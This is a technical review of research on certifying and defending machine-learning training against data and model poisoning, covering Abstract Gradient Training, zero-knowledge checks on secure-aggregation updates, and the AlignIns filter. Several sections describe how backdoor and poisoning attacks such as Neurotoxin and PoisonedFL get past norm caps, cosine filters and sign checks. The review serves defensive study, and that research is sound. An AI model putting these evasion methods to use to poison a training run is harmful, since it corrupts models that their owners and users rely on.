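*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a certificate that needs no noise. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, runs alongside ordinary training and keeps, for each parameter, an interval containing every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed attack.

Trying every attack is infeasible because there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose ten examples out of 60,000, even before counting the possible replacements. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for linear classifiers and an attacker who changes only labels, deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes can flip a prediction is NP-complete. Abstract Gradient Training avoids the search by accepting intervals that are wider than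 necessary.

Suppose the attacker may replace up to n of the b examples in a batch with anything at all. Training then goes as follows:

1. Each parameter's interval starts as a single number, because the attacker can't change the starting point.
2. For every example in the batch, the trainer calculates a lower and an upper limit on each entry of the gradient. These limits hold for all parameter values within the current intervals. The trainer cuts off any limit beyond ±κ, where κ is the clipping threshold.
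3. To get the highest possible average for an entry, the trainer drops the n smallest upper limits and puts κ in their place. To get the lowest, it drops the n largest lower limits and puts −κ in their place.
4. It subtracts the learning rate times the highest average from the bottom of the parameter's interval, and the learning rate times the lowest average from the top. This gives the interval for the next step.

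The second step uses interval arithmetic. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The trainer carries such ranges forwards through the network to the output and then backwards to the gradient.

In symbols, the limits on each entry of the averaged gradient are

highest = (sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ) / b

lowest = (sum of the b − n smallest lower limits − nκ) / b

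At one point, the printed proofs in both papers add up all b gradients instead of b − n, which can make the limit too small. The theorems have the correct sum.

If the parameters are fixed and κ = 0.1, replacing one example in a batch of 100 changes each entry by at most 0.2 in the sum, or 0.002 in the average. The change is usually smaller. Suppose an entry averages 0.01 over the clean batch and ranges from −0.03 to 0.05. Replacing the −0.03 with 0.1 raises the average to 0.0113, and replacing the 0.05 with −0.1 lowers it to 0.0085. With a learning rate of 1, a parameter starting at 1 ends between 0.9887 and 0.9915, compared with 0.99 in clean training.

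After training, the trainer runs a test input through the network with the final intervals in place of the parameters. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed attack can change the prediction. To cover backdoor attacks, the trainer also replaces the input with a range wide enough to include any trigger up to a set size.

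This works even if the training data is already poisoned. If an attacker replaced n examples, undoing the attack also means replacing n examples, so the model that clean data would have produced lies within the intervals too. That model would therefore have made the same certified predictions. The proof assumes that the attacker can't change the order of the data, the starting parameters or settings such as the learning rate.

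### Why arbitrary examples require clipping

Without clipping, there would be no value to substitute for the dropped gradients in the third step. In a regression model with squared error, for example, each training point's gradient is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the label. An attacker who submits a label of a billion gets a gradient of roughly that size, and a larger label gives a larger gradient. The intervals for the average gradient and for any parameter it affects would therefore be unbounded. Sosnin and colleagues state that they can give no guarantee against arbitrary added data in this case. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one worker can set a plain average to any value also relies on gradients having unlimited length.

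Other attackers are easier to limit. If the attacker may only alter each example by up to a fixed distance or flip labels between known classes, the trainer can calculate the worst gradient directly and doesn't need to clip. If the attacker may only delete examples, the trainer drops the n most helpful gradients and adds nothing. In principle, a known range for the data, such as 0 to 255 for pixels, would also limit the gradient of an arbitrary example. The exact method in the 2025 paper requires such a range, but a limit based on the worst possible image could be very loose.

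Sosnin and colleagues clip each gradient entry separately instead of clipping the norm, as DP-SGD does. With κ = 0.1, the gradient (0.3, 0.05) becomes (0.1, 0.05), which turns it by about 17 degrees. Norm clipping would have kept its direction. They chose per-entry clipping because it suits interval arithmetic. Norm clipping multiplies every entry by a factor that depends on all the entries, which is harder to track when each entry is known only to within a range.

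### The box of reachable updates

The intervals for the averaged gradient form a box that contains every gradient the attacker could produce in that step. Multiplying this box by minus the learning rate gives a box that contains every update the attacker could produce. Because the second box limits each coordinate on both sides, it can restrict an update's direction as well as its length.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the clean average gradient is (0.01, 0.001), and the attacker can shift each entry by up to 0.002. The first entry stays between 0.008 and 0.012, so the attacker can't reverse its sign. The second can range from −0.001 to 0.003, so its sign could reverse. Every gradient within these ranges still points within 15 degrees of the clean one. Unlike FLTrust, the method needs no trusted data for this limit, because it computes the limit from the gradients in the batch and assumes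 that at most n are poisoned.

The restriction weakens as the number of parameters grows. Suppose a model has a million parameters and every entry of the clean average is 0.001 or −0.001, so the average has length 1. A shift of 0.002 in every entry can reverse the gradient, so the box no longer excludes any direction. Cutting off each entry at 0.1 allows a single gradient of length 100. A norm cap of 0.1 on each example would have been much stricter, because replacing one example in 100 could then move the average by a total distance of at most 0.002.

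The box also contains many updates that no attacker could produce. The trainer computes the worst case for each parameter separately, but an attacker has to choose one set of n examples to replace, and the set that would raise one parameter the most is rarely the set that would raise another the most.

### Why the intervals widen

The intervals can only stay the same or get wider, even when ordinary training would bring the possible models closer together. For example, a model with one parameter θ and loss θ²/2 has gradient θ, so a training step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9. If θ starts between 0.05 and 0.06, it should end between 0.045 and 0.054, a slightly narrower range.

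Interval arithmetic instead treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated. It combines the lowest parameter, 0.05, with the highest gradient, 0.06, to get a lower bound of 0.044, and the highest parameter with the lowest gradient to get an upper bound of 0.055. The interval widens from 0.01 to 0.011, although no value of θ could produce either bound.

New poisoning at each step widens the interval further. If θ starts at its best value, 0, and the attacker can shift the gradient by up to 0.002 in either direction at every step, each new width is 1.1 times the old one plus 0.0004. The interval is 0.006 wide after ten steps and 0.18 wide after 40. The real range never exceeds 0.004, because training keeps moving θ back toward 0. Clipping eventually stops the exponential growth, since a clipped gradient can't vary by more than 2κ, but by then the interval may be too wide to certify anything.

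The method also assumes that the attacker can replace n examples in every batch. A developer who wants to certify against ten poisoned examples in a whole dataset must allow for ten in each batch, because they might all end up in the same batch. Larger batches help by diluting the n replacements, and fewer training steps limit how much the intervals grow. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require one or both.

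In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues tested how much of the width of the parameter bounds reflects what an attacker could actually do. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points in a plane for 14 steps, with an attacker who could flip one label. The problem was small enough to try all 128 flips. They compared interval arithmetic with an exact method, which describes training as a set of equations and uses an optimisation program to find each parameter's lowest and highest possible values. The program can handle several steps together or start afresh after each step from a box, which records only a range for each parameter.

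| Method | Total width of all intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The last method's intervals were exact, since some label flip produced each endpoint. Compared with them, the range from interval arithmetic was 22 times too wide, even for ten parameters and 14 training steps. Solving each step exactly removed less than half of the excess. Most of the rest came from keeping only a separate range for each parameter between steps, which discards the relationships between parameters. However, the last method doesn't scale, because its equations need a copy of the model for every training step.

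### What the experiments certify

The larger experiments all use interval arithmetic or a somewhat tighter relative. They come from the 2024 paper, and the 2025 paper repeats them.

| Task | Parameters trained | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household power use | About 650, in a network with 50 hidden units | 10,000 | 1 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | About 330, in a linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
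| Detecting disease in retinal scans | The dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Predicting steering angles | The last layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 |

The digit model's batch contained the entire training set, so its training run had three steps. Power use was the easiest task to certify. Sosnin and colleagues obtained meaningful limits on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. Wider and deeper networks had looser limits.

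Abstract Gradient Training was compared with two other methods on handwritten digits, against an attacker who flips labels. Deep partition aggregation divides the training data among many models and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so 100 of them can't overturn a lead of 201 votes. This method certified higher accuracy than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels, but it required 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. The other method, randomised smoothing for linear models, did worse than Abstract Gradient Training when there were few flips and better when there were many.

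For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network without images of the rarest disease, then fine-tuned one layer on batches in which 3,000 of the 6,000 images showed that disease and might be poisoned. If certified accuracy falls below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, the certificate can't rule out that fine-tuning made the model worse. Certified accuracy fell to this threshold with about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the new images. When the attacker altered pixels instead, it fell below the threshold with about 500 altered images and changes of slightly more than 0.02 per pixel. The limits were weaker against an attacker who could replace images and labels freely.

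Only that last case depends on clipping. The paper reports that with a larger κ, certified accuracy rose and ordinary accuracy fell somewhat. "Larger" is probably a mistake for "smaller", which would mean stronger clipping, because the attacker's term in the formula, nκ/b, grows with κ.

The certificate against backdoors was instead weak because the network was already vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. Even when no training data was poisoned, a trigger that changed each pixel by up to 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, so no limit on the training data could have given a better result.

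The limits were also checked against simple attacks. Randomly mislabelling retinal scans lowered accuracy considerably, but not below the certified minimum. In a test with arbitrary replacements on the power data and κ = 0.05, the effects of the attacks stayed well inside the limits. This gap could mean that the intervals are too wide or that the attacks are too weak, and no exact method can settle which for networks of this size.

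Both papers put the typical running time at less than twice that of ordinary training, but the measured times per step were under that limit for only two of the four tasks. Each step took 2.1 times as long for the power data and almost ten times as long for the retinal scans.

The method has come closest to a language model in a privacy experiment by Sosnin and colleagues, who classified film reviews as positive or negative. They trained a network of about 77,000 parameters on top of GPT-2, an early language model, without changing GPT-2. They clipped gradient entries at 0.02 and made three passes over the data, with a batch size larger than the dataset.

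Certifying the training of a large language model would be far harder. Such a model has billions of parameters and trains for many thousands of steps, and the intervals would keep widening throughout. It also has many layers, and the limits tend to loosen exponentially with depth. Interval arithmetic gives especially loose results for losses that compare many classes, and a language model chooses each next word or word fragment from tens of thousands, compared with ten classes for the digit model.

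## Checking updates the server cannot read, 2021–2026

Certificates for a training run require every example's gradient, and cosine checks require every client's update. A server that uses secure aggregation has neither, because it can read only the sum of the updates. Operators accept this limit because the server could reconstruct some of a client's data from a single update. Since 2021, researchers have built systems in which each client proves that its hidden update meets some condition.

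### How masks hide an update

The protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) hides clients' updates with random masks that cancel when the updates are summed. Each pair of clients agrees on a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The clients calculate modulo some number k, so results wrap around to 0 on reaching k and a masked value looks random.

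Suppose numbers wrap around at k = 100, and clients A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 25, and B and C on 70. The first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it. A sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68, B sends 5 − 40 + 70 = 35, and C sends 4 − 25 − 70 = −91, which wraps around to 9. The messages add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the sum of 3, 5 and 4. In practice, clients round their entries to integers and do this for every parameter. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) notes that the protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway.

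If C had used a poisoned value of 54, the server would have seen a total of 62. It might notice that the total was unusual, but it could not tell which client to exclude. The server can still compare the sum with a reference direction, but if the sum fails that check, it has to discard the whole round. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single malicious client could then stop training by spoiling every round.

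### Proving a condition on a hidden vector

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement concerns a commitment, a number that a client computes from a secret value and some randomness. The commitment hides the value, but the client can't later claim to have committed to a different one.

A common type, the Pedersen commitment, has the form

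C = gᵛhʳ

where v is the value, r is random, and g and h are public elements of a group in which recovering exponents is infeasible. Multiplying commitments to 3 and 5 gives a commitment to 8, so a server can add up values it can't see. It can also compute an inner product with a public vector. If C₁ and C₂ commit to the two entries of an update u, then C₁² · C₂³ commits to 2u₁ + 3u₂, the inner product of u with (2, 3).

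An inner product of two hidden vectors is harder, because the server can't multiply hidden values in this way. To prove that its update u is within a norm cap M, a client commits to the square of each entry, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that their sum, u · u, is at most M².

A cosine of at least τ (a positive threshold) with a public reference y requires two conditions:

y · u ≥ 0 and (y · u)² ≥ τ² (y · y)(u · u)

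The first condition excludes updates that point backwards, which squaring would otherwise let through. Since y · y is public and a norm cap already needs u · u, the only extra inner product is y · u. For y = (1, 0), u = (3, 4) and τ = 0.5, the second condition compares 3² = 9 with 0.5² × 25 = 6.25, so the update passes.

The table counts the inner products that each kind of check needs.

| Check | 30 clients | 1,000 clients | Who can compute them |
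|---|---|---|---|
| Norm cap | 30 | 1,000 | Each client alone |
| Cosine with a public reference | 60 | 2,000 | Each client alone |
| Cosine with the sum of all updates, each already scaled to length 1 | 31 | 1,001 | Only someone who can read every update |
| Cosine between every pair of clients | 435, plus 30 norms | 499,500, plus 1,000 norms | Two clients together, for each pair |

Pairwise checks such as FoolsGold's require more inner products, and each one also involves two clients' private vectors, so neither client can prove anything about it without a joint computation.

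### RoFL

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added proofs that each update's length is within a limit to secure aggregation. Clients send commitments instead of masked values, and the randomness in the commitments serves as the mask. The server checks each client's proof, discards updates whose proofs fail, and recovers only the sum of the rest.

The proof must rule out large updates whose squared norm wraps around to a small number. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared norm of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0 and would pass any cap. RoFL therefore also requires the client to prove that no single entry exceeds the cap.

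The server sets the cap at 1.5 times the median of the update norms that clients report. Clients don't have to prove that these norms are correct, because a minority of false reports can't move the median far. Like FLAME's cap, this one shrinks as honest updates shrink.

The proofs require a lot of computation and communication. For an update with 262,000 entries, a client needed 157 seconds on a powerful machine, or 514 seconds on a weaker one, to prove that the update's Euclidean norm was within the cap. The client had to send 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Lycklama and colleagues also tested whole training rounds with 48 clients and a CIFAR-10 network of 273,000 parameters. The two slowest times are extrapolations.

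| Method | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Euclidean cap | 2,250 seconds | 85% |
| Euclidean cap on compressed updates | 208 seconds | 82% |
| Cap on every entry | 2,216 seconds | 85% |
| Cap on a random sample of entries | 131 seconds | 85% |

The overhead matters less when training is slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, the sampling method raised the time per round from 881 to 1,114 seconds.

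To compress updates, clients train only 40,000 numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into changes to the full model. This confines every update, honest or malicious, to a 40,000-dimensional subspace and so restricts its direction, though Lycklama and colleagues use the method only to save computation.

In the sampling method, the server picks which entries to check after the clients have committed to them. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, a server that checks about 3,700 entries will miss all the bad ones less than once in 100 million times, however large the model is. But the method is much weaker against an attacker who changes only a few entries. Lycklama and colleagues say such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. That may be true of backdoors, but an attacker who wants to ruin accuracy could in principle raise one constant in the output layer until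 the model gave every input the same label. The server would sample that entry in little more than 1% of rounds.

A cap on each entry still allows long updates, as does the per-entry clipping in Abstract Gradient Training. With 273,000 parameters, a limit of 0.01 per entry allows an update with a length of about 5.2.

### Which backdoors the caps stopped

The backdoor experiments capped the Euclidean norm of updates and used handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. Lycklama and colleagues tried three attacks designed to stay within a cap. The simplest was the projected attack that Sun and colleagues had used. Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest clients rarely update, and Anticipate simulates future rounds to find an update whose effect will last.

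Some backdoors targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars. Without a cap, a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by boosting its update. Caps of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped all three attacks. Without a cap, a client that attacked in every round kept the backdoor's success above 95% on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. Caps of 1 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

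Caps failed when enough clients were malicious. With the median-based cap, the digit backdoor almost never succeeded when attackers made up 6.6% or less of each round's clients, but its success rate passed 50% when they made up 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor's success rate passed 50% when half of the clients were malicious.

Backdoors on rare inputs, such as European-style 7s or Southwest Airlines planes, were harder to stop. A cap still blocked a boosted attack in a single round, but one malicious client taking part in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10%. The attacker could also make common inputs rare by adding a pattern of pixels, which raised the success rate by more than 85 points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

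Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A model has to learn unusual examples from the few clients that hold them, and it learns the attacker's examples in the same way, so a cap tight enough to block the attacker's examples would also stop the model from learning the unusual ones.

They consider the remaining attack unlikely in practice, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part so consistently. However, *Attack of the Tails* planted edge-case backdoors under a cap with an attacker who took part in only one round in ten.

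### Proving direction against a public reference

Several designs apply the same kind of proof to direction. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), each client proves that its model is close enough to a public server reference in both cosine and Euclidean distance. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) turns a cosine threshold into a proof that a hidden number, the difference between the two sides of the squared condition, is not negative. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), the client proves the value of the cosine between its complete model and a benchmark model. As with FLAME's printed algorithm, comparing complete models can give a cosine near 1 even when the updates point in opposite directions.

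EIFFeL is more general because it enforces any check that a client can express as additions and multiplications with public parameters, including a cosine threshold. Its proofs need several verifiers, so the clients check one another under the server's supervision. This flexibility makes it slow. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, measured 152 seconds per client for an update with only 10,000 entries.

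Zhu and colleagues' own system, RiseFL, relies on inner products with public vectors, which take little computation. The server and clients generate several thousand random vectors, and each client proves that the sum of its update's squared inner products with them is below a limit. On average, each squared inner product equals the squared norm of the update. Zhu and colleagues report that clients compute these proofs up to 53 times faster than RoFL's, and they say the method extends to cosine checks. The cap on the norm is slightly loose because the sum varies at random and the server must leave a margin to avoid rejecting honest clients. With 4,000 vectors and the margin they suggest, an update about 15% over the cap would pass roughly half the time.

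Once a system can prove length, proving direction therefore takes little extra work. The reference is a harder problem because clients must know it to prove anything about it. If FLTrust's server published its reference update, for example, attackers could use it directly instead of estimating it.

### Filtering by cosine in public

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use proofs for a different purpose. Their server reads every update, and it is the clients who can't trust the server. A round works as follows:

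1. Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes commitments to the entries and to the original length. It gives the actual values to the server.
2. The server adds up the scaled vectors to form the reference.
3. It accepts every client whose cosine with the reference reaches a public threshold.
4. It restores the accepted updates to their original lengths, averages them and publishes the result.

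The server then proves that it calculated every cosine correctly, applied the threshold to every client and averaged exactly the accepted updates. Other clients and outside auditors can check the proof without learning anyone's update, or which or how many clients the server rejected. Hiding the rejections makes it harder for attackers to learn how close to the threshold they can go. In the basic version, a server colluding with a client could accept a vector of the wrong length in the first step. An optional proof by each client prevents this.

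Lesaignoux and colleagues chose the sum as the reference because comparing every pair of updates would take too many resources. Scaling stops a long update from dominating the sum, but attackers can still dominate it by sending updates that point in the same direction. Suppose 24 honest clients have cosines of 0.1 with each other, and six attackers send the same vector, at right angles to the honest updates. The attackers' cosine with the sum is then 0.56 and the honest clients' is 0.31, so any threshold that removes the attackers also removes the honest clients.

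The threshold in the timing tests was 0.903. For 30 honest clients to reach it, the cosines between their vectors would have to be about 0.81, and honest updates often have far lower cosines. The paper refers to the vectors both as updates and as models, and a threshold this high would suit complete models better.

The proofs as written also do not limit the original length that the server restores in the last step. An accepted update with a cosine of 0.9 has a sideways component of 0.44 times its length, so a client that claimed a length of 100 could push the sum sideways by 44. A norm cap would fix this, and proving it would add little to the proofs because each client has already committed to its length.

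For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that the server needs 108 seconds to produce the proofs and an auditor needs 9 seconds to check them. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the estimates rise to 30 minutes and 14 minutes, and checking the optional client proofs adds another 28 minutes. They argue this is acceptable for groups of institutions such as hospitals, where collecting the data takes far longer.

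They tested the filter on handwritten characters, artificial data and tweets, with 10–40% of clients malicious. Averaged over six attacks, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points for the median of each parameter and 4.1 for Krum, so the filter was about as robust as the median, and its computation is easier to prove. FLAegis, the group's earlier filter without proofs, lost 1.8 points. Three other filters lost 10 to 22 points because each failed badly against some attacks.

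On handwritten characters, the filter reportedly classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. That is surprising for the mimic attack, because a copied update has the same cosine as the honest original, so the filter must accept or reject both. All six attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether the filter stops backdoors.

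## Finer direction checks and attacks on them, 2022–2026

Neurotoxin (2022) is a backdoor attack that exploits the fact that honest clients change some parameters far more than others in each round. A malicious client checks which of the server's model parameters changed most in the previous round and avoids changing them. Later honest updates to the remaining parameters are small, so they take longer to overwrite the backdoor. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) tested a version that avoids the top quarter of parameters in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. If the entries of the combined update follow a bell curve, that quarter accounts for about 72% of the update's squared length.

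Because the attackers avoid the same parameters, their updates also resemble one another, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, Neurotoxin succeeded only 1.5% of the time against FoolsGold, while an ordinary backdoor succeeded 83.3% of the time. The pattern was reversed for MultiKrum on CIFAR-100, where Neurotoxin succeeded 99.2% of the time and the ordinary backdoor 1.8%.

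SparseFed should remove much of a Neurotoxin update because it applies only the largest entries of the combined change. But it saves the remaining entries for later rounds, so an attacker who repeats the same change might still succeed.

### AlignIns

The defence that Xu and colleagues propose, AlignIns, measures each update's direction in two ways. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine between each client's update and the current model's parameter vector.
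2. For each parameter, it finds the sign that most clients' updates share.
3. It takes the largest 30% of each client's entries, ignoring sign, and calculates what share of them match the majority sign.
4. For both measures, it calculates how many standard deviations each client lies from the median. It discards any client more than one standard deviation away, in either direction, on either measure.
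5. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

Suppose the three largest entries by magnitude in a client's ten-parameter update are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.5. If the majority sign is positive for all three, the client's sign agreement is 2/3. If the median agreement is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.05, this client is 2.7 standard deviations below the median, and the server discards its update.

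The sign check looks only at the largest 30% of entries, which keeps thousands of tiny, nearly random ones from hiding the pattern in the rest but leaves part of the update unchecked. If the entries follow a bell curve, the ignored 70% hold about 22% of the squared length, so the unchecked part is 47% as long as the whole update.

Attackers who work together also influence the vote. If 16 honest clients split at random on a parameter's sign and four attackers all choose the same sign, the attackers' sign wins about 77% of the time. Neurotoxin uses parameters that honest clients barely change, and in these, attackers may therefore agree with the majority about as often as honest clients do on their own large entries. This is one reason to combine sign agreement with a second measure.

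The cut-off is strict. If the two measures were independent and normally distributed, only 47% of clients would pass, even if all of them were honest. The cut-off is also less robust than the term "median-based" suggests, because a single extreme client can inflate the standard deviation. If 19 clients have cosines near 0 and one has a cosine of 1, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the server accepts cosines it would otherwise have rejected.

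### What the filter and the clipping contribute

The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them malicious, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 150 rounds. The attackers put a plus-shaped trigger on half of their images. When clients held similar data, either direction check alone kept the attack success rate below 4%. With uneven data, the checks did much worse:

| Parts of AlignIns in use | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
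|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 94.07% | 80.65% |
| Cosine with the model | 77.58% | 83.86% |
| Both | 47.04% | 83.65% |
| Both, then clipping | 1.70% | 82.88% |

Under plain averaging, the same attack succeeded 86.33% of the time, so the sign check alone was worse than no defence. A filter can help attackers if it removes more honest clients than malicious ones. For example, if four of 20 clients are attackers and the server discards ten honest clients, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 40%.

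Clipping made the largest difference. Xu and colleagues say it evens out the lengths of honest updates and makes malicious ones easier to detect. But it can't help detection within a round because, as they also note, shortening an update changes neither its cosine nor its signs. It could help in later rounds by leaving the model less corrupted. It also directly limits the effect of any malicious update the filter misses.

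The table has no row for clipping alone, so it doesn't show how much the direction checks contribute to the final result. Dao and colleagues had found that clipping alone did little against a similar attack on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the checks matter, but they used a different cap and different client data.

The choice of 30% is also uncertain. When the server used the cosine check without clipping, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time if the server compared the largest 30% of entries, 77.9% with 50% and 61.8% with 70%. If small entries only added noise, 70% should have been the worst setting. Attack success instead peaked at 50%, which may mean that results vary by 15 points or more from run to run.

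How well the defence works also depends on its cut-offs. For an attacker who kept its model within a set distance of the server's, the success rate was 2.3% with both cut-offs at one standard deviation and 81.3% with both at two. Tightening only the cosine cut-off, from one standard deviation to half, raised the rate from 2.3% to 63.6%. An operator cannot find the best setting without knowing which attack to expect.

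At the chosen settings, AlignIns held the average success rate of three attacks on unevenly split data to 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.6% and 98.7% under plain averaging. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. When the server picked 20 of 100 clients in each round, the success rate on uneven data was 1.9%.

### What the theorem assumes

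Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far AlignIns's result can be from the honest clients' average. Let n be the number of clients, m the number of attackers and c the clipping threshold. Let ν be the average variance of honest clients' gradients due to random batches, and ζ a limit on how much the clients' true gradients differ. The expected squared distance is at most

κ = (1 + m/(n − 2m)) · ((2/ε + 1)(2ν + ζ) + 8c²)

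The proof requires that m is below n/(3 + ε) for some positive ε, that clients use a small enough learning rate, and that the filter keeps at least n − 2m updates.

The proof uses the direction checks only in the last condition. A filter that kept the same number of clients at random would have the same guarantee, because the proof allows every attacker to pass and relies on clipping to limit the damage. With 20 clients and four attackers, the filter must keep at least 12 clients, but only nine would pass the default cut-offs if the two measures were independent and normally distributed.

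The limit is also very loose. In this example ε must be below 2, so κ is at least 10.7c² even if honest clients agree perfectly, which allows a distance of about 3.3c. Clipping already keeps the server's result no longer than c. If the honest average is no longer than c either, the two are at most 2c apart even when they point in opposite directions, so the theorem rules out nothing further.

A second result bounds how far the final model can drift from one trained without attackers. The bound contains a factor of at least 2 raised to the sum of the squared server learning rates. If the learning rate stays at 1, its starting value in the experiments, that factor exceeds 10⁴⁵ after 150 rounds. This is too loose to be a useful guarantee, so the evidence for AlignIns is almost entirely experimental.

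### Attackers who know the checks

Two tests gave the attackers some knowledge of AlignIns. In one, each malicious client copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. In the other, each client gave every entry of its update the majority sign. The backdoor succeeded at most 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on CIFAR-100.

The second attack is easy to catch, because agreement of 100% is as unusual as very low agreement. An attacker who aimed for the median agreement would be harder to detect. The tests also don't show how well these attacks work without a defence, and changing the signs of a backdoored update may itself destroy the backdoor. Ordinary accuracy was about 88% on CIFAR-10, which matches the experiments with similar data across clients, where either check alone had been enough. Neither attack appears to have been tried in the harder setting, where the checks failed without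 clipping.

An attacker who knows the rule has to match the cosine, the sign agreement and the norm. As with Huang and colleagues' filter, three numbers leave most of the update's direction unconstrained.

### The cosine near convergence

Xu and colleagues argue that direction stays informative late in training, when updates are too short for their lengths to be of much use. The opposing argument is that honest updates near convergence are mostly noise, so their directions are no longer informative. Both arguments are partly right, because a direction check can use the cosine in two ways.

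Some defenses, such as FLTrust, treat a high cosine as evidence that an update is honest. This works less well as training goes on, because noise lowers the cosines between honest updates. When the random part of an update is ten times as long as the part clients share, two honest updates have a cosine of about 0.01, and weighting updates by cosine gives honest clients little more weight than a random vector.

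The other way is to look for clients that differ from the rest, as AlignIns does. Noise can make this easier. If the noise is spread evenly over a million parameters, its cosine with the current model is typically about 0.001. Honest clients then have cosines close to zero, so an attacker with a cosine of 0.05 stands out. Real gradient noise is less evenly spread, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that honest updates become nearly perpendicular to the model.

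This helps only against attackers who ignore the check. An attacker who knows about it can remove the part of its update that lies along the model. If the cosine between the two is 0.05, this shortens the update by about 0.1%. Noise also makes it easier to match honest clients' sign agreement. If honest clients agree with the majority on 80% of their large entries, the attacker has to do the same, but if noise has reduced their agreement to 55%, the attacker can oppose the majority on almost half of its large entries.

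As training converges, the outlier check restricts careful attackers less and less, though it can still detect careless ones. The AlignIns experiments don't show how much this matters in practice, because they report accuracy and attack success for whole training runs rather than how well the filter separates malicious clients from benign ones in early and late rounds.

### One direction for the whole run

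Many attacks on overall accuracy partly cancel their own effects over successive rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how often the signs in a malicious update change from one round to the next. In a test on handwritten digits with trimmed mean as the defence, one earlier attack reversed more than 35% of its signs in every round. Another reversed about 10% per round for nearly 1,000 rounds and did a lot of damage, but it later reversed more than 40% per round, and the model recovered.

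PoisonedFL picks a random sign for each parameter at the start, and every fake client pushes the parameter in that direction in every round. The attacker adjusts the size of the push to keep the server from discarding it. The attacker sees only the models that the server sends out, and doesn't know the defence or any honest client's data or updates.

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the honest gradient, so a small step along it does little harm. But steps in the same direction add up across rounds, and a network that moves far enough in almost any direction stops working.

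The experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and a tenth of them took part in each round. The table gives error rates on two of the five datasets. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90% on the digits and 99% on Purchase, which has 100 classes.

| Defence | Digits, no attack | Digits, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm cap | 2.3% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 70.7% |
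| MultiKrum | 2.1% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 73.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 53.9% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 67.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 28.1% |

Xie and colleagues explain that these defences weaken the attacker's push in each round but rarely remove it. In their measurements, over 90% of the parameters ended up moving in the direction the attacker chose.

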